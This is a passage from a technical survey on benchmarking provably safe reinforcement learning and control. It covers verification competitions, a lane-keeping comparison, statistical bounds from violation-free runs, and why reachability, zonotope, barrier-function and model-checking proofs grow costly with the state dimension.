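The cart-pole is probably difficult because of the number of commands. The network issues one every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to enclose its output 500 times over 10 seconds, compared with 50 times for the quadrotor. Each enclosure can add some error. CORA verified the problem in 227 seconds, but only after its developers had reduced the starting ranges to 40% of their original width. No other tool verified it.

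The way a controller was trained also makes a large difference to how hard it is to verify, even when the state dimension is the same. The navigation problem has two networks of the same size for the same robot, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method that uses whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach failed on the ordinary network and verified the set-trained one in 8 seconds.

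### What a reinforcement learning benchmark could adopt

The competition has solved several organisational problems that researchers working on provably safe methods still have. All teams download the same equations and networks, and they submit their tools as software packages that run automatically on the same server. Anyone can rerun the published code. "Unknown" is an accepted answer, so a team can report how far its method gets without changing the task until the method works.

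Keeping the problems and the server fixed also makes it possible to measure progress from year to year. JuliaReach verified the double pendulum in 40 minutes in 2025 and in 14 minutes in 2026, and its developers can attribute the difference to their revised software. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 problems, however, and the tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same ones as the year before. Sasaki and colleagues suggest harder problems for the future, with larger networks and richer dynamics.

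Even in this competition, results are not always comparable. The immrax tool can only analyse networks that update their command continuously, while the problems specify updates at fixed intervals. As a result, it falsified the single pendulum problem, which the other three tools verified. In 2024, the competition also included GoTube, whose enclosures hold only with a confidence level that the user chooses, so its "verified" results carried a weaker guarantee. A reinforcement learning benchmark would need to record the timing of commands and the type of guarantee.

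A benchmark's designers could reuse several plants, but plants with the same name can have different physics. The competition's single pendulum uses a gravitational acceleration of 1 instead of 9.81. Its cart-pole and the one in safe-control-gym both draw on equations by Florian (2007), but the controller commands an acceleration in one and a force in the other.

The competition's proofs are the main part that does not carry over to provably safe reinforcement learning. The tools verify networks that are already trained and stay fixed. A provably safe agent changes its policy throughout training, so its guarantee has to hold for any policy. At CORA's speed on the quadrotor, verifying every version over a thousand policy updates would take more than nine hours, and the agent would still need a safe alternative whenever a version failed verification.

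The time limit is another obstacle, because a proof that the quadrotor behaves well for 5 seconds does not cover what happens afterwards. With a control-invariant set, a controller can keep the system safe for as long as it runs. To turn one of these problems into a benchmark for provably safe reinforcement learning, designers would have to remove the network and add a reward, disturbance bounds and a set of starting states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely.

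Safety functions could still use part of this software. To check an action, a safety function has to use the plant's equations to compute where a set of states could lead after one time step, which these tools already do between two commands. This calculation is much smaller than following a network for 5 seconds, so the competition times don't show whether it would be fast enough. On the quadrotor, the safety function would have to finish within 0.1 seconds, before the next command is due.

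## What a benchmark should measure when safety is claimed to be proven

Researchers usually score safety by counting violations in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), for example, reports the running total of violations over 500,000 steps, averaged over ten seeds. Such counts can't rank methods with sound proofs and correct code, because these all score zero, as they did in Krasowski and colleagues' experiment. The counts can also favor an agent without a proof. In a lane-keeping comparison by Yun and colleagues, one such agent was safe in every test episode, while a method from the provably safe group was not.

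### The lane-keeping comparison

The task uses a unicycle model of a car with three state variables: lateral position, speed and heading. The car must stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. The car is rewarded for following a path that swings 2.5 m to either side, which would take it out of the lane. Yun and colleagues trained eight methods with ten seeds each and ran every trained agent for 1,000 episodes of 20 seconds.

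| Method | Grouped as provably safe | Safe episodes | Furthest outside the lane | Lateral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty of 1 | No | 1.8% | 8.12 m | 0.53 m |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | No | 100% | 0 m | 1.11 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | No | 30.0% | 1.03 m | 0.52 m |
| CPO | No | 64.2% | 76.94 m | 2.51 m |
| CBF-RL (barrier filter) | Yes | 100% | 0 m | 1.75 m |
| Model predictive shielding | Yes | 97.8% | 0.67 m | 0.68 m |
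| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed backup | Yes | 100% | 0 m | 0.97 m |
| Yun and colleagues, learned backup | Yes | 100% | 0 m | 0.53 m |

The lateral error is the root mean square distance from the path, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

The reward function explains why the two penalised agents behaved differently. In each step, the agent loses $50\,(e/1.8)^2$ points for being $e$ metres to the side of the path. When the path is 2.5 m out, a car at the edge of the lane is 0.7 m from it and loses about 7.6 points. Leaving the lane removes this loss but incurs the penalty, so it increases the agent's reward when the penalty is 1 but not when it is 1,000. The perfect score therefore came from a penalty large enough for this task, but on the team's quadrotor task, an agent with the same penalty broke the rule in about one episode in a thousand.

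A policy that is safe in one test can also fail when the conditions change. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) trained a cart-pole agent on episodes of 200 steps. The agent had no proof of safety but was perfectly safe in tests of that length. In episodes of 1,000 steps, its measured safety fell to almost zero, while the shielded version stayed at 100%.

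The shield in that experiment, the method that scored 97.8% in the lane, simulates the agent's proposed action and then a backup policy. If the backup policy reaches a known safe set of states within a fixed number of steps, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. Bastani proves by induction that this keeps the system safe, provided the dynamics are known and deterministic and the episode starts in the known safe set.

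Yun and colleagues suggest that the failures came from chattering, in which the shield switches rapidly between the agent and the backup policy near the lane's edge. Chattering can make the motion erratic, but it cannot invalidate the inductive safety proof by itself, because each accepted action still leaves a verified way back to safety. A premise of the proof or part of the implementation must also have failed.

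The starting states are one possible explanation. Yun and colleagues accepted a starting state if their own backup policy could recover from it, and used the same rule for all methods. The shield had a different backup policy, which may not have been able to recover from all of those states. Their implementation includes a best-effort action for when recovery fails, which cannot happen if the theorem's premises hold.

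So the 97.8% doesn't refute the theorem, and the penalised agent still has no proof of safety even though it scored 100%. A benchmark should still count violations, but as a pass-or-fail test for every method with a claimed proof. If a method fails, its team should find out which premise of the proof was false before anyone ranks it. Averaging the failures into a score would hide which premise was false, and that is the most useful information they contain.

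The count in this comparison also excludes training, when the penalised agent could learn about the penalty only by leaving the lane. Yun and colleagues trained the shielded agent without its shield, and their own backup policy also learned from simulated failures. Training this way does no damage in a simulator, but a benchmark should record it because a team could not train a real car the same way.

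### What clean runs can establish

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode. The probability of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean runs leave plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

*Physical AI* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. For one lane-keeping policy that completed 1,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. Showing at the same confidence level that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes would take about three million episodes without a failure.

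If there are failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces this formula. It is the value of $p$ at which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. For a policy with 22 failures in 1,000 episodes, close to the shield's average, the bound is about 3.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this method to decide whether a trained policy is reliable enough to deploy, and each result is specific to the level of noise in the test.

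Pooling the ten penalised agents gives 10,000 clean episodes and a bound of 0.03%, but only on their average failure rate. If one agent failed in 0.3% of episodes and the other nine never failed, the average would still be 0.03%. The pooled bound is also weak evidence about an eleventh agent trained the same way, because for that question each training run counts as one trial. Ten clean trials are consistent with up to 26% of training runs producing an agent with a noticeable failure rate.

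Choosing the best of several tested policies weakens the bound further. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) shows that the bounds for all the tested policies must then hold at once. If ten independent bounds each hold with 95% confidence, the guaranteed probability that all ten hold is 60%. Restoring 95% confidence for all ten together raises each policy's bound after 1,000 clean episodes from 0.3% to about 0.53%.

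These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Trials on physical robots may share a set-up or an operator, so they may not be independent. In the lane-keeping test, the dynamics are deterministic and the path is fixed, so episodes differ only in where the car starts. A thousand episodes without a safety violation are evidence only about those starting states on that path, with no wind or sensor error.

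A proof covers every starting state and disturbance that its assumptions allow, so even a long series of runs without a violation is a different kind of evidence. Papers sometimes confuse the two. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) describes 100 trials without a violation as "demonstrating formal safety guarantees", but those trials alone bound the failure rate at about 3%, and any formal guarantee has to come from the theory. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is clearer because it lists the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of safety in a separate column from the violations counted during training.

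### Task performance at equal safety

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compares reward and violations as two separate objectives, because a single score can hide the trade-off between them. Methods that never violate the rule don't have this trade-off, so it is natural to compare them by how well they do the task.

In the lane-keeping task, a car that stays in the lane can't follow the outer parts of the path, so its lateral error is at least 0.35 m. A car that ignores the path and drives straight down the middle has an error of $2.5/\sqrt2 = 1.77$ m. The barrier filter's error of 1.75 m is therefore about as bad as not trying to follow the path. Yun and colleagues' learned backup has an error of 0.53 m, which is close to the 0.35 m minimum and no worse than the errors of the agents that kept leaving the lane. A benchmark should publish such reference values for every task, because readers can't judge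 from the reward alone how much room for improvement remains.

Measured performance depends on how the reward weights different errors. The version with the learned backup has a speed error of 0.80 m/s, compared with 0.43 m/s for the version with the hand-designed backup. It still scores much better, because the reward weights squared lateral error (in m²) about 19 times as heavily as squared speed error (in m²/s²). The order would reverse only if speed errors counted about one and a half times as much as lateral errors. The result is robust here, but designers should check whether the order depends on the weights before they fix them.

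The path matters too. Like the stabilisation tasks, a path well inside the lane would hardly separate a cautious method from a permissive one.

Averages that suit performance can mislead about safety. Taking the mean over the middle half of the seeds keeps one failed training run from dominating the lateral error, but for safety it discards the worst agents, which matter most. For the heavily penalised quadrotor agents, the share of safe episodes averaged this way rounds to 100%, although the worst seed was safe in only 99.8% of episodes.

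### The share of the safe set that a method recovers

Task performance mixes the quality of the certificate with the skill of the learned policy. Wang and colleagues separate the two by assessing each certificate on its own and then using it to filter the same task controller. To assess a certificate on its own, researchers can compare its safe set $S$ with the largest possible one, $S^*$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{volume of } S\cap S^*}{\text{volume of } S^*} .$$

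Yun and colleagues report 98.18% coverage for the unicycle. They computed $S^*$ numerically by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and compared the two sets on a grid of 256 lateral positions and 241 headings, all at a speed of 5 m/s.

This figure comes from a new backup policy that the team trained for the coverage study, with 3 seconds to recover. The backup policy in the lane-keeping comparison had only 1 second, so the figure does not describe that agent. The shorter limit makes a large difference at high speed because the known safe set contains only speeds near 5 m/s, and a car that brakes at up to 5 m/s² needs about 1.3 seconds to reach it from 12 m/s. With a 1-second limit, the method therefore cannot count a car driving straight down the middle at 12 m/s as safe, even though it is.

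The choice of 5 m/s also favours the method, because the car then starts at the speed the backup policy has to return it to. Coverage over all speeds could be lower. A benchmark should therefore fix the region and the recovery time, and require teams to report coverage for the certificate their agent actually uses.

A percentage also depends on the set in the denominator. For a linear system, *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) compares its safe set with the largest control-invariant set and comes close to it. For a nonlinear system, it compares its safe set with a smaller one from a simpler, conservative method, which doesn't show how much of the true safe set is still missing.

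In higher dimensions, finding the largest safe set usually takes too much computation. For their quadrotor, Yun and colleagues instead measured the share of sampled states from which the backup policy recovered. Some of those states may have been unrecoverable under any controller, so 100% may not be attainable.

Coverage doesn't count false positives, so a set that wrongly includes unsafe states could still score 100%. A benchmark has to report wrongly accepted states separately, and even one disproves the certificate. Coverage also weights all missing states equally, although the task's best path may run through the few per cent next to the lane's edge.

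A safety filter can have a large safe set and still override the agent inside it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares filters by the states in which they leave the agent's command unchanged. For example, a car may be approaching a level crossing with no train in sight. Model predictive shielding checks whether the car could follow the agent's commands for one more step and then brake. If braking would leave the car on the tracks, the shield intervenes, even though driving on would be safe. A related filter, gatekeeper, also checks whether the car could follow the agent's commands for longer and brake on the far side.

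Kim and colleagues prove that, for a given agent and backup policy, gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does. After more training, the agent proposes different actions, so the same filter may intervene in different states.

### Computing time, preparation and assumptions

Yun and colleagues' method takes 0.34 milliseconds on average to make a decision in the lane-keeping task, where the car needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. They measured the decision time on a graphics processor, after compilation and warm-up. A small processor on a robot could take far longer.

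An average can also hide rare slow decisions. The 10,000 test episodes contain four million decisions, so if one in a million were late, there would be about four late decisions and the average would barely change. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) states that its measured times do not guarantee worst-case performance. Its test set of 2,560 random filtering problems includes 640 with no solution, which is a useful precedent because a filter must also respond in time when it finds no safe action. A benchmark should use a fixed processor, report the slowest decision and count every missed deadline as a failure.

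Fast decisions may depend on lengthy preparation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) distinguishes the work of constructing a certificate from the work of using it. Predictive filters require less of the first but more of the second. Yun and colleagues spent 14 minutes training the backup policy for the car and a little over four hours training the driving policy. Only the 14 minutes count as time spent on safety, since the check works with any driving policy. That figure omits the time people spent designing the small known safe set and its controller. It also doesn't show how much of the work has to be repeated when the safety rule changes.

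The assumptions behind a proof affect all the other measures. A method that allows for sensor error has to brake harder, as the car in front of the wall did, so its stronger guarantee would lower its scores for performance and coverage. Yun and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics, so a method that tolerates disturbances would be at a disadvantage in their comparison. A benchmark avoids this if it fixes the disturbance and error bounds and excludes proofs that cover less.

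Code can also depart from the theorem it implements. In Yun and colleagues' version of the barrier filter, the code adjusts the action to satisfy the barrier condition, then clips it to the car's physical limits. The clipped action may no longer satisfy the condition, so 100% safe episodes don't confirm that the proof covers what the car did. Their own theorem assumes exact constraints along the whole backup path, but their code checks 21 points using a solver with a small tolerance. They argue that smooth dynamics and fast sampling cover the gaps between points. A benchmark should require the error margin needed for this argument to hold.

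### Reimplemented rivals and independent checks

Yun and colleagues gave all methods the same task, reward and seeds. For the barrier filter, they tried six values of its main parameter and two penalty weights. They used their own method's network sizes and training settings for the other methods wherever these applied. This may not be a fair comparison, because settings that suit one algorithm can be poor for another.

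The results for CPO suggest that this happened. Its lateral error of 2.51 m is worse than a car would get by driving straight ahead, and one agent ended up 77 m outside the lane. That looks more like failed training than a limit of the method, and Ji and colleagues' results for three implementations of CPO showed how much the code alone can change the results. The barrier filter's poor result is also hard to interpret, because Yun and colleagues blame the certificate they computed for it, and a specialist might have found a larger one. The comparison between the two versions of their own method is more reliable, because only the backup policy differs.

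A benchmark could require each team to submit its certificate as a file, along with the model and its bounds, for a separate program to check. Other teams could then use the certificate as published, without rebuilding it. If the check covered the executed action, it would also expose gaps like the one in the barrier filter.

Such a file is easier to check for some techniques than for others. Wang and colleagues point out that a safety certificate, unlike a certificate in complexity theory, need not be efficient to verify. The checker has to confirm that in every state on the boundary of the safe set, some allowed action keeps $h$ from falling. For the car and the wall, one line of algebra proves this for the whole boundary, but for a large nonlinear system the check may be as hard as finding the certificate.

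Some certificates can include their own evidence. Bastani establishes a known safe set by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which proves that they are never negative. Finding such a sum may take a long search, but anyone can check it by multiplying out, as with $x^2-2x+2=(x-1)^2+1$. For methods with a backup policy, the checker would need a proof only for the small known safe set and could rerun the backup policy from any other state.

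Held-out disturbances would test whether an agent had merely adapted to the public test. The organisers would publish the bounds on gusts and sensor errors but keep the actual values secret until all entries were in. Such an agent could fail, as Bastani's did in longer episodes, while a valid proof would still hold because the values would stay within the published bounds.

Random disturbances are a weak test, however. If a violation requires ten consecutive gusts in the strongest tenth of the permitted range, ten gusts drawn uniformly at random will all be that strong with a probability of one in ten billion. The organisers should instead search for the most harmful permitted sequence. Even if the search found no violation, that would not prove safety, so held-out tests can complement a certificate check but not replace it.

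Neither measure would make performance comparisons fair, because a rival with a valid certificate can still have a badly trained policy. A benchmark could avoid much of this problem by letting developers enter their own agents, as the verification competition does with tools, and keeping the entries for later comparisons. For methods whose developers don't take part, it could set an equal tuning budget and publish every configuration tried.

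## Why proofs become expensive as the state dimension grows

Yun and colleagues could compare their certificate with the largest possible safe set for a car with three state variables, but not for a quadrotor with ten. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes high-dimensional and partially observable settings as the main barrier to scaling the methods it reviews. The difficulty with high dimensions is usually called the curse of dimensionality, but the term covers several different problems, and nonlinearity hampers some proof techniques more than the number of variables does.

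### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the grid

Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, positive where the state is allowed and negative where it is forbidden. For the car and the wall, $g$ is the distance to the wall. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe safety as a game in which the controller tries to raise the margin and the disturbance tries to lower it. The smallest margin over a horizon $T$, with both sides playing as well as they can, is the value function

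$$V(x)=\min_{\gamma}\;\max_{a}\;\min_{0\le s\le T} g(x(s)) ,$$

where $a$ is the control over time. The disturbance follows a strategy $\gamma$, which may react to the control at every instant but cannot foresee it. A state is safe over the horizon if $V(x)$ is positive.

For the car, full braking is always best and the horizon only has to be long enough for it to stop, so $V=d-v^2/10$, the certificate from the first section. Most systems have no such formula. Software then starts from $V=g$ at the final time and works backwards through the equation

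$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{a}\min_{b}\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,a,b)=0 ,$$

where $f$ is the system's dynamics and $b$ the disturbance. (This version gives the margin at the end of the horizon, and a small change covers every moment before it.) The maximising action also provides a failsafe controller.

The software usually solves this equation on a grid, with one value of $V$ for every combination of state values. The next table assumes 100 points per dimension, 8 bytes per value and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

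| State dimension | Grid points | Memory | Time to update every point once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | 80 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | $10^8$ | 800 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 800 million terabytes | 3,200 years |

A full solution takes many such updates. Nonlinear dynamics and disturbances add comparatively little work, because the software computes the maximum and minimum one grid point at a time. Bansal and colleagues list this as an advantage of the technique, along with its ability to represent safe sets of any shape.

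Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2018 survey that puts the limit at four state dimensions. Chen and Tomlin (2015) write in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* that problems become intractable at about five. The exact limit depends on the grid's resolution. A six-state grid with 50 points per dimension needs 125 gigabytes, which fits on a large server, but the boundary of the safe set is less accurate than on a finer grid.

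Faster hardware raises the manageable number of dimensions slowly, since each extra dimension needs 100 times the memory and computation. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is meant to run while the robot is moving. One test problem, a pursuit between two vehicles, has three state variables and uses a grid of about a million points. On a coarser grid, the new solver's unsafe set differed from an existing solver's by four cells out of about 11,200. Both solvers use the same numerical scheme, so this agreement is good evidence that the code is correct but doesn't bound the distance to the exact solution. A hard guarantee would need such a bound, or a safety margin large enough to cover the error.

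Splitting the system into smaller parts helps much more. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) splits a ten-state quadrotor model into two four-state parts and one two-state part. At 100 points per dimension, the split reduces the grid from $10^{20}$ points to about 200 million. The paper builds on a framework that updates the safe set as the system learns, which had been demonstrated only on a two-state system.

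*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) shows that decomposition can give exact results for some systems whose parts are coupled. In the planar quadrotor, for example, horizontal and vertical motion both depend on the tilt but not on each other, so each can form a four-state part together with the tilt and tilt rate. The safety specification has to split in the same way. A ceiling meets this condition because it concerns only the vertical part, but a round obstacle does not because it involves both positions at once. Decomposition therefore extends the technique to particular ten-state systems, but not to ten-state systems in general.

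### Set-based reachability and the cost of nonlinearity

Set-based reachability avoids the grid by describing a set of states with relatively few numbers. A zonotope, the kind of set used in Krasowski and colleagues' safety test, consists of a centre and a list of directions called generators. A ten-state zonotope with 50 generators takes 510 numbers to store. A program moves it through a linear system by multiplying the centre and generators by a matrix, and adds a disturbance by appending the disturbance's generators to the list. For most types of set, the cost grows only polynomially with the state dimension.

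For a nonlinear system, the program first replaces the dynamics with a linear model and adds a disturbance large enough to cover the error. This error grows roughly with the square of the set's width. A quadrotor at hover thrust loses about 0.2 m/s² of lift at a tilt of 12 degrees and 0.85 m/s² at 24 degrees, so doubling the range of tilts roughly quadruples the disturbance. The larger disturbance widens the enclosure, which increases the error in the next step.

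Splitting the set into smaller pieces reduces the error, but the computation again grows exponentially with the number of states. Halving the width in every direction gives $2^n$ pieces, which is 4 for two states, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces to verify the quadrotor in the 2026 competition. Splitting only the directions that cause most of the error takes less computation, if the program can identify them.

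*Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, by Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff, uses zonotopes to construct the certificate itself. Its algorithm, which supplied the safe sets for Krasowski and colleagues' experiment, searches for the largest control-invariant zonotope that respects the state and input limits.

This search is too hard to carry out directly, so the algorithm starts with a guess based on the linearised system. In each round, it keeps the directions of the generators fixed and adjusts only their lengths, which gives a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle reliably. The set's volume never shrinks from one round to the next. These rounds use approximate reachable sets, so the algorithm checks the final set with rigorous enclosures. If the check fails, it enlarges the approximations and tries again.

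Of 13 test systems with between 2 and 20 state variables, the algorithm produced a verified set for 12, taking at most about two minutes each on a laptop. The largest, a chain of ten masses connected by nonlinear springs and dampers, took 124 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for a single mass. The chain has ten times as many state variables but took only about 16 times as long.

However, the chain is an easy system for its size because each mass has its own actuator and interacts only with its neighbours. The one failure was the pendubot, a two-link arm with only four state variables but a single control input. Schäfer and colleagues also cannot bound the number of rounds or guarantee that the final check will succeed, so the polynomial bound on computation applies to each round and not to the whole search.

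*Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis* (Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) measures how much of the safe set the linear approximation loses. Its new algorithm keeps the second-order terms of the dynamics and lets the set's centre move. The table compares the new algorithm with the earlier one on chains of up to five masses.

| State dimension | Volume, new set divided by old | Equivalent ratio per direction | Average solver time per round, new | Average solver time per round, old |
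|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.42 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 4.9 s | 0.49 s |
| 6 | 156 | 2.3 | 19.1 s | 0.75 s |
| 8 | 247 | 2.0 | 76.2 s | 1.5 s |
| 10 | 1,009 | 2.0 | 128.5 s | 1.9 s |

The third column is the $n$-th root of the volume ratio. With ten state variables, the new set has about a thousand times the volume but is only about twice as wide in an average direction. Volume exaggerates differences in high dimensions, which also affects the coverage measure from the previous section. A safe set that is 10% too narrow in every direction covers 81% of the largest set in two dimensions but only 35% in ten. A benchmark should therefore not compare coverage percentages between tasks of different dimension.

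Nonlinearity also matters when the dimension stays the same. Among the two-state systems, the new algorithm enlarged the set by 6% for a single mass on a spring and by 130% for a cart with nonlinear damping. Among the four-state systems, the volume ratio was 2.4 for a robot arm and 126 for the pendubot. Both algorithms found a verified set for the pendubot in this comparison, so the earlier failure depended on the set-up and does not show that the linear approach cannot handle the system.

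### Why a compact set can be costly to use

A program can describe the same set in several ways, and some descriptions are much larger than others. A ten-dimensional box, for example, has 20 flat sides, called facets, but 1,024 corners. Schäfer and colleagues note that this growth limits methods that work through the corners to low dimensions. Zonotopes can likewise have too many facets to work through in high dimensions.

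Krasowski and colleagues' safety test needs the facets, since each row of $Cs\le q$ describes one of them. In an $n$-dimensional zonotope, $n-1$ generators span each facet, as *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes* (2015) explains. Every choice of $n-1$ generators can give a facet and an identical one on the opposite side. With $m$ generators, the number of facets is therefore at most

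$$2\binom{m}{n-1} ,$$

a bound stated in *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019). A cube has three generators in three dimensions, and the formula gives its six faces. A generic zonotope, one whose generators have no special alignment, reaches the bound.

With 20 generators, this gives 40 facets for two states, 31,008 for six and 335,920 for ten. In practice the number of generators has to grow with the dimension, or the set becomes too crude. Schäfer and colleagues use five per state in their experiments, which gives the following facet counts.

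| State dimension | Generators | Numbers needed to store the zonotope | Largest possible number of facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 84 | 2,280 |
| 6 | 30 | 186 | 285,012 |
| 10 | 50 | 510 | About 5 billion |
| 20 | 100 | 2,020 | About $2.6\times10^{20}$ |

The algorithm can find a safe set for 20 state variables in two minutes, but listing that set's facets could take more numbers than the ten-state grid has points. Krasowski and colleagues limited their comparison to the pendulum and the planar quadrotor because of the need to list facets, although they already had an algorithm that could produce safe sets for larger systems.

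A program can also test whether the reachable set lies inside the safe set without computing any facets. Let the reachable set have centre $c_1$ and generators $G_1$, and the safe set $c_2$ and $G_2$. The first set lies inside the second if there are a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\beta$ such that

$$G_1=G_2\Gamma,\qquad c_2-c_1=G_2\beta,\qquad |[\Gamma,\beta]|\,\mathbf{1}\le\mathbf{1} .$$

These conditions are linear in $\Gamma$ and $\beta$, so a standard solver can check them quickly. Because they are sufficient but not necessary, the test may reject some safe actions. An exact test is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

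The three corrections would not benefit equally from this test. Failsafe replacement could use it as it stands. Projection can include the same conditions in its optimisation, but this adds variables, 1,050 of them if the safe set has 50 generators and the reachable set has 20. Masking still needs an explicit description of the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues planned versions of their methods that work directly with generators, which would allow the comparison to include larger systems.

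### Finding a valid control barrier function

A control barrier function is cheap to use once someone has found it. If the dynamics are linear in the action, the barrier condition in a given state is one linear limit on the action, however many state variables there are. The expensive part is proving beforehand that an allowed action meets this limit in every safe state:

$$\max_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\;\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,a)\;\ge\;-\alpha(h(x))\qquad\text{for all } x \text{ with } h(x)\ge 0 .$$

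Actuator limits are a common reason why a plausible function fails. Suppose a designer overestimates the car's maximum braking as 6 m/s² and chooses $h=d-v^2/12$. On the boundary, where $h=0$, the condition becomes $a\le-6$. The car can only brake at 5 m/s², so no allowed action satisfies the condition and the filter has no solution. Using the distance alone, $h=d$, also fails. Its rate of change is $-v$ regardless of the current action, so the condition doesn't restrict the action and cannot hold at the wall unless the car has already stopped.

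Schäfer and colleagues list three ways to obtain a barrier function. A designer can guess it from knowledge of the application, but it is then hard to guarantee that the filter always has a solution. A program can construct it from trajectories, but this may take a lot of computation. The third way is sum-of-squares optimisation, which works for systems with polynomial dynamics.

Bastani's known safe set relied on this kind of proof. It requires writing a polynomial $p$ in the form

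$$p(x)=z(x)^\top Q\,z(x) ,$$

where $z$ lists all products of the state variables up to half the degree of $p$, and $Q$ is a matrix that makes the right-hand side a sum of squares. A solver searches for $Q$. If $p$ has degree 8, the matrix has 15 rows for two states, 210 for six and 1,001 for ten. The number of distinct entries grows from 120 to 22,155 and then to about half a million, and the solver has to keep the whole matrix valid at once.

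For a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial and much slower than a grid's. But a low-degree polynomial may describe only a small part of the safe set, and raising the degree takes much more computation. A related technique, based on occupation measures, has produced sets for six-dimensional systems with fewer actuators than directions of motion. Schäfer and colleagues describe these sets as over-approximations of the largest control-invariant set. They can't serve as safety certificates because they may include states that no controller can keep safe.

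Kushwaha and Biron name two further open problems for barrier filters. The filter may not always have a solution, and the system may deadlock, which means it stays safe but can no longer make progress. High dimension does not directly cause either failure, but both become harder to rule out when nobody can inspect the safe set on a plot.

### Predictive control and its terminal set

Predictive control leaves most of the work until the system is running. In the simplest case, without disturbances, the safety function looks for actions $a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}$ such that

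$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,a_k),\qquad x_k\in\mathbb{X},\qquad x_N\in\mathbb{S}_T ,$$

where $\mathbb{X}$ contains the allowed states and the terminal set $\mathbb{S}_T$ is control-invariant. The terminal set ensures that the system can stay safe after the plan ends. It has to come from one of the other techniques, but it can be much smaller than a full safe set, because the planned actions cover the distance to it.

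A planner needs more steps to reach a small terminal set. If a car's terminal set contains only states in which the car is stationary, a car moving at 10 m/s needs four half-second steps of full braking to reach it. A planner limited to three steps finds no solution and treats the state as unsafe, even with 100 m of empty road ahead. A larger terminal set would let it find a solution within three steps.

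The number of unknowns in a plan grows slowly with the state dimension. For a quadrotor with ten state variables and four inputs, a 20-step plan has 280 unknowns, and doubling the number of state variables raises this to 480. If the dynamics are linear and the allowed sets have flat sides, finding a plan is a convex problem. With nonlinear dynamics the problem is generally non-convex, so a solver may miss a safe plan that exists or run past the deadline.

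Disturbances make the search even harder because the plan has to keep every state they could produce within the limits. The designer must either compute reachable sets online or shrink the limits in advance. Krasowski and colleagues write that robust predictive control of fast systems is often restricted to linear models and that moving obstacles are difficult to include. The largest system with predictive control among the general papers in their survey is Wabersich and Zeilinger's three-dimensional quadrotor, which has no hard guarantee.

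### State explosion in model checking

Model checking works with a finite list of states, and every new variable multiplies the length of that list, an effect researchers call state explosion. An agent on a board with 100 cells has 100 possible states. With one moving opponent there are 10,000, and with three there are 100 million, as many as in a four-dimensional grid with 100 points per dimension. Thirty switches that can be on or off give more than a billion combinations.

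To apply the technique to a continuous system, a program divides the state space into cells. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) represents the dynamics as a directed graph and searches it for the largest invariant set. The graph needs an arrow from each cell to every cell the system could reach next. If the possible next states form a region as wide as one cell, that region can overlap two cells along each dimension, or $2^n$ cells for $n$ state variables. Each cell can then need 4 arrows per action with two state variables and 1,024 with ten, and the number of cells grows too. Coarser cells save memory, but they add arrows for movements the real system can't make, so the method rejects more safe actions.

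Model checking does handle complex rules well. A rule that depends on past events, such as waiting at a red light, needs a small memory, which the program tracks as one more discrete variable. If that variable has five possible values, the model has at most five times as many states.

### Which difficulty dominates

The state dimension is the main limit for Hamilton-Jacobi grids, finite models and the conversion of zonotopes into facets. The other techniques often reach a different limit first.

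| Technique | Main bottleneck | Largest example discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | State dimension | About 4 states directly, 10 after decomposition |
| Invariant zonotopes | Nonlinearity | 20 states |
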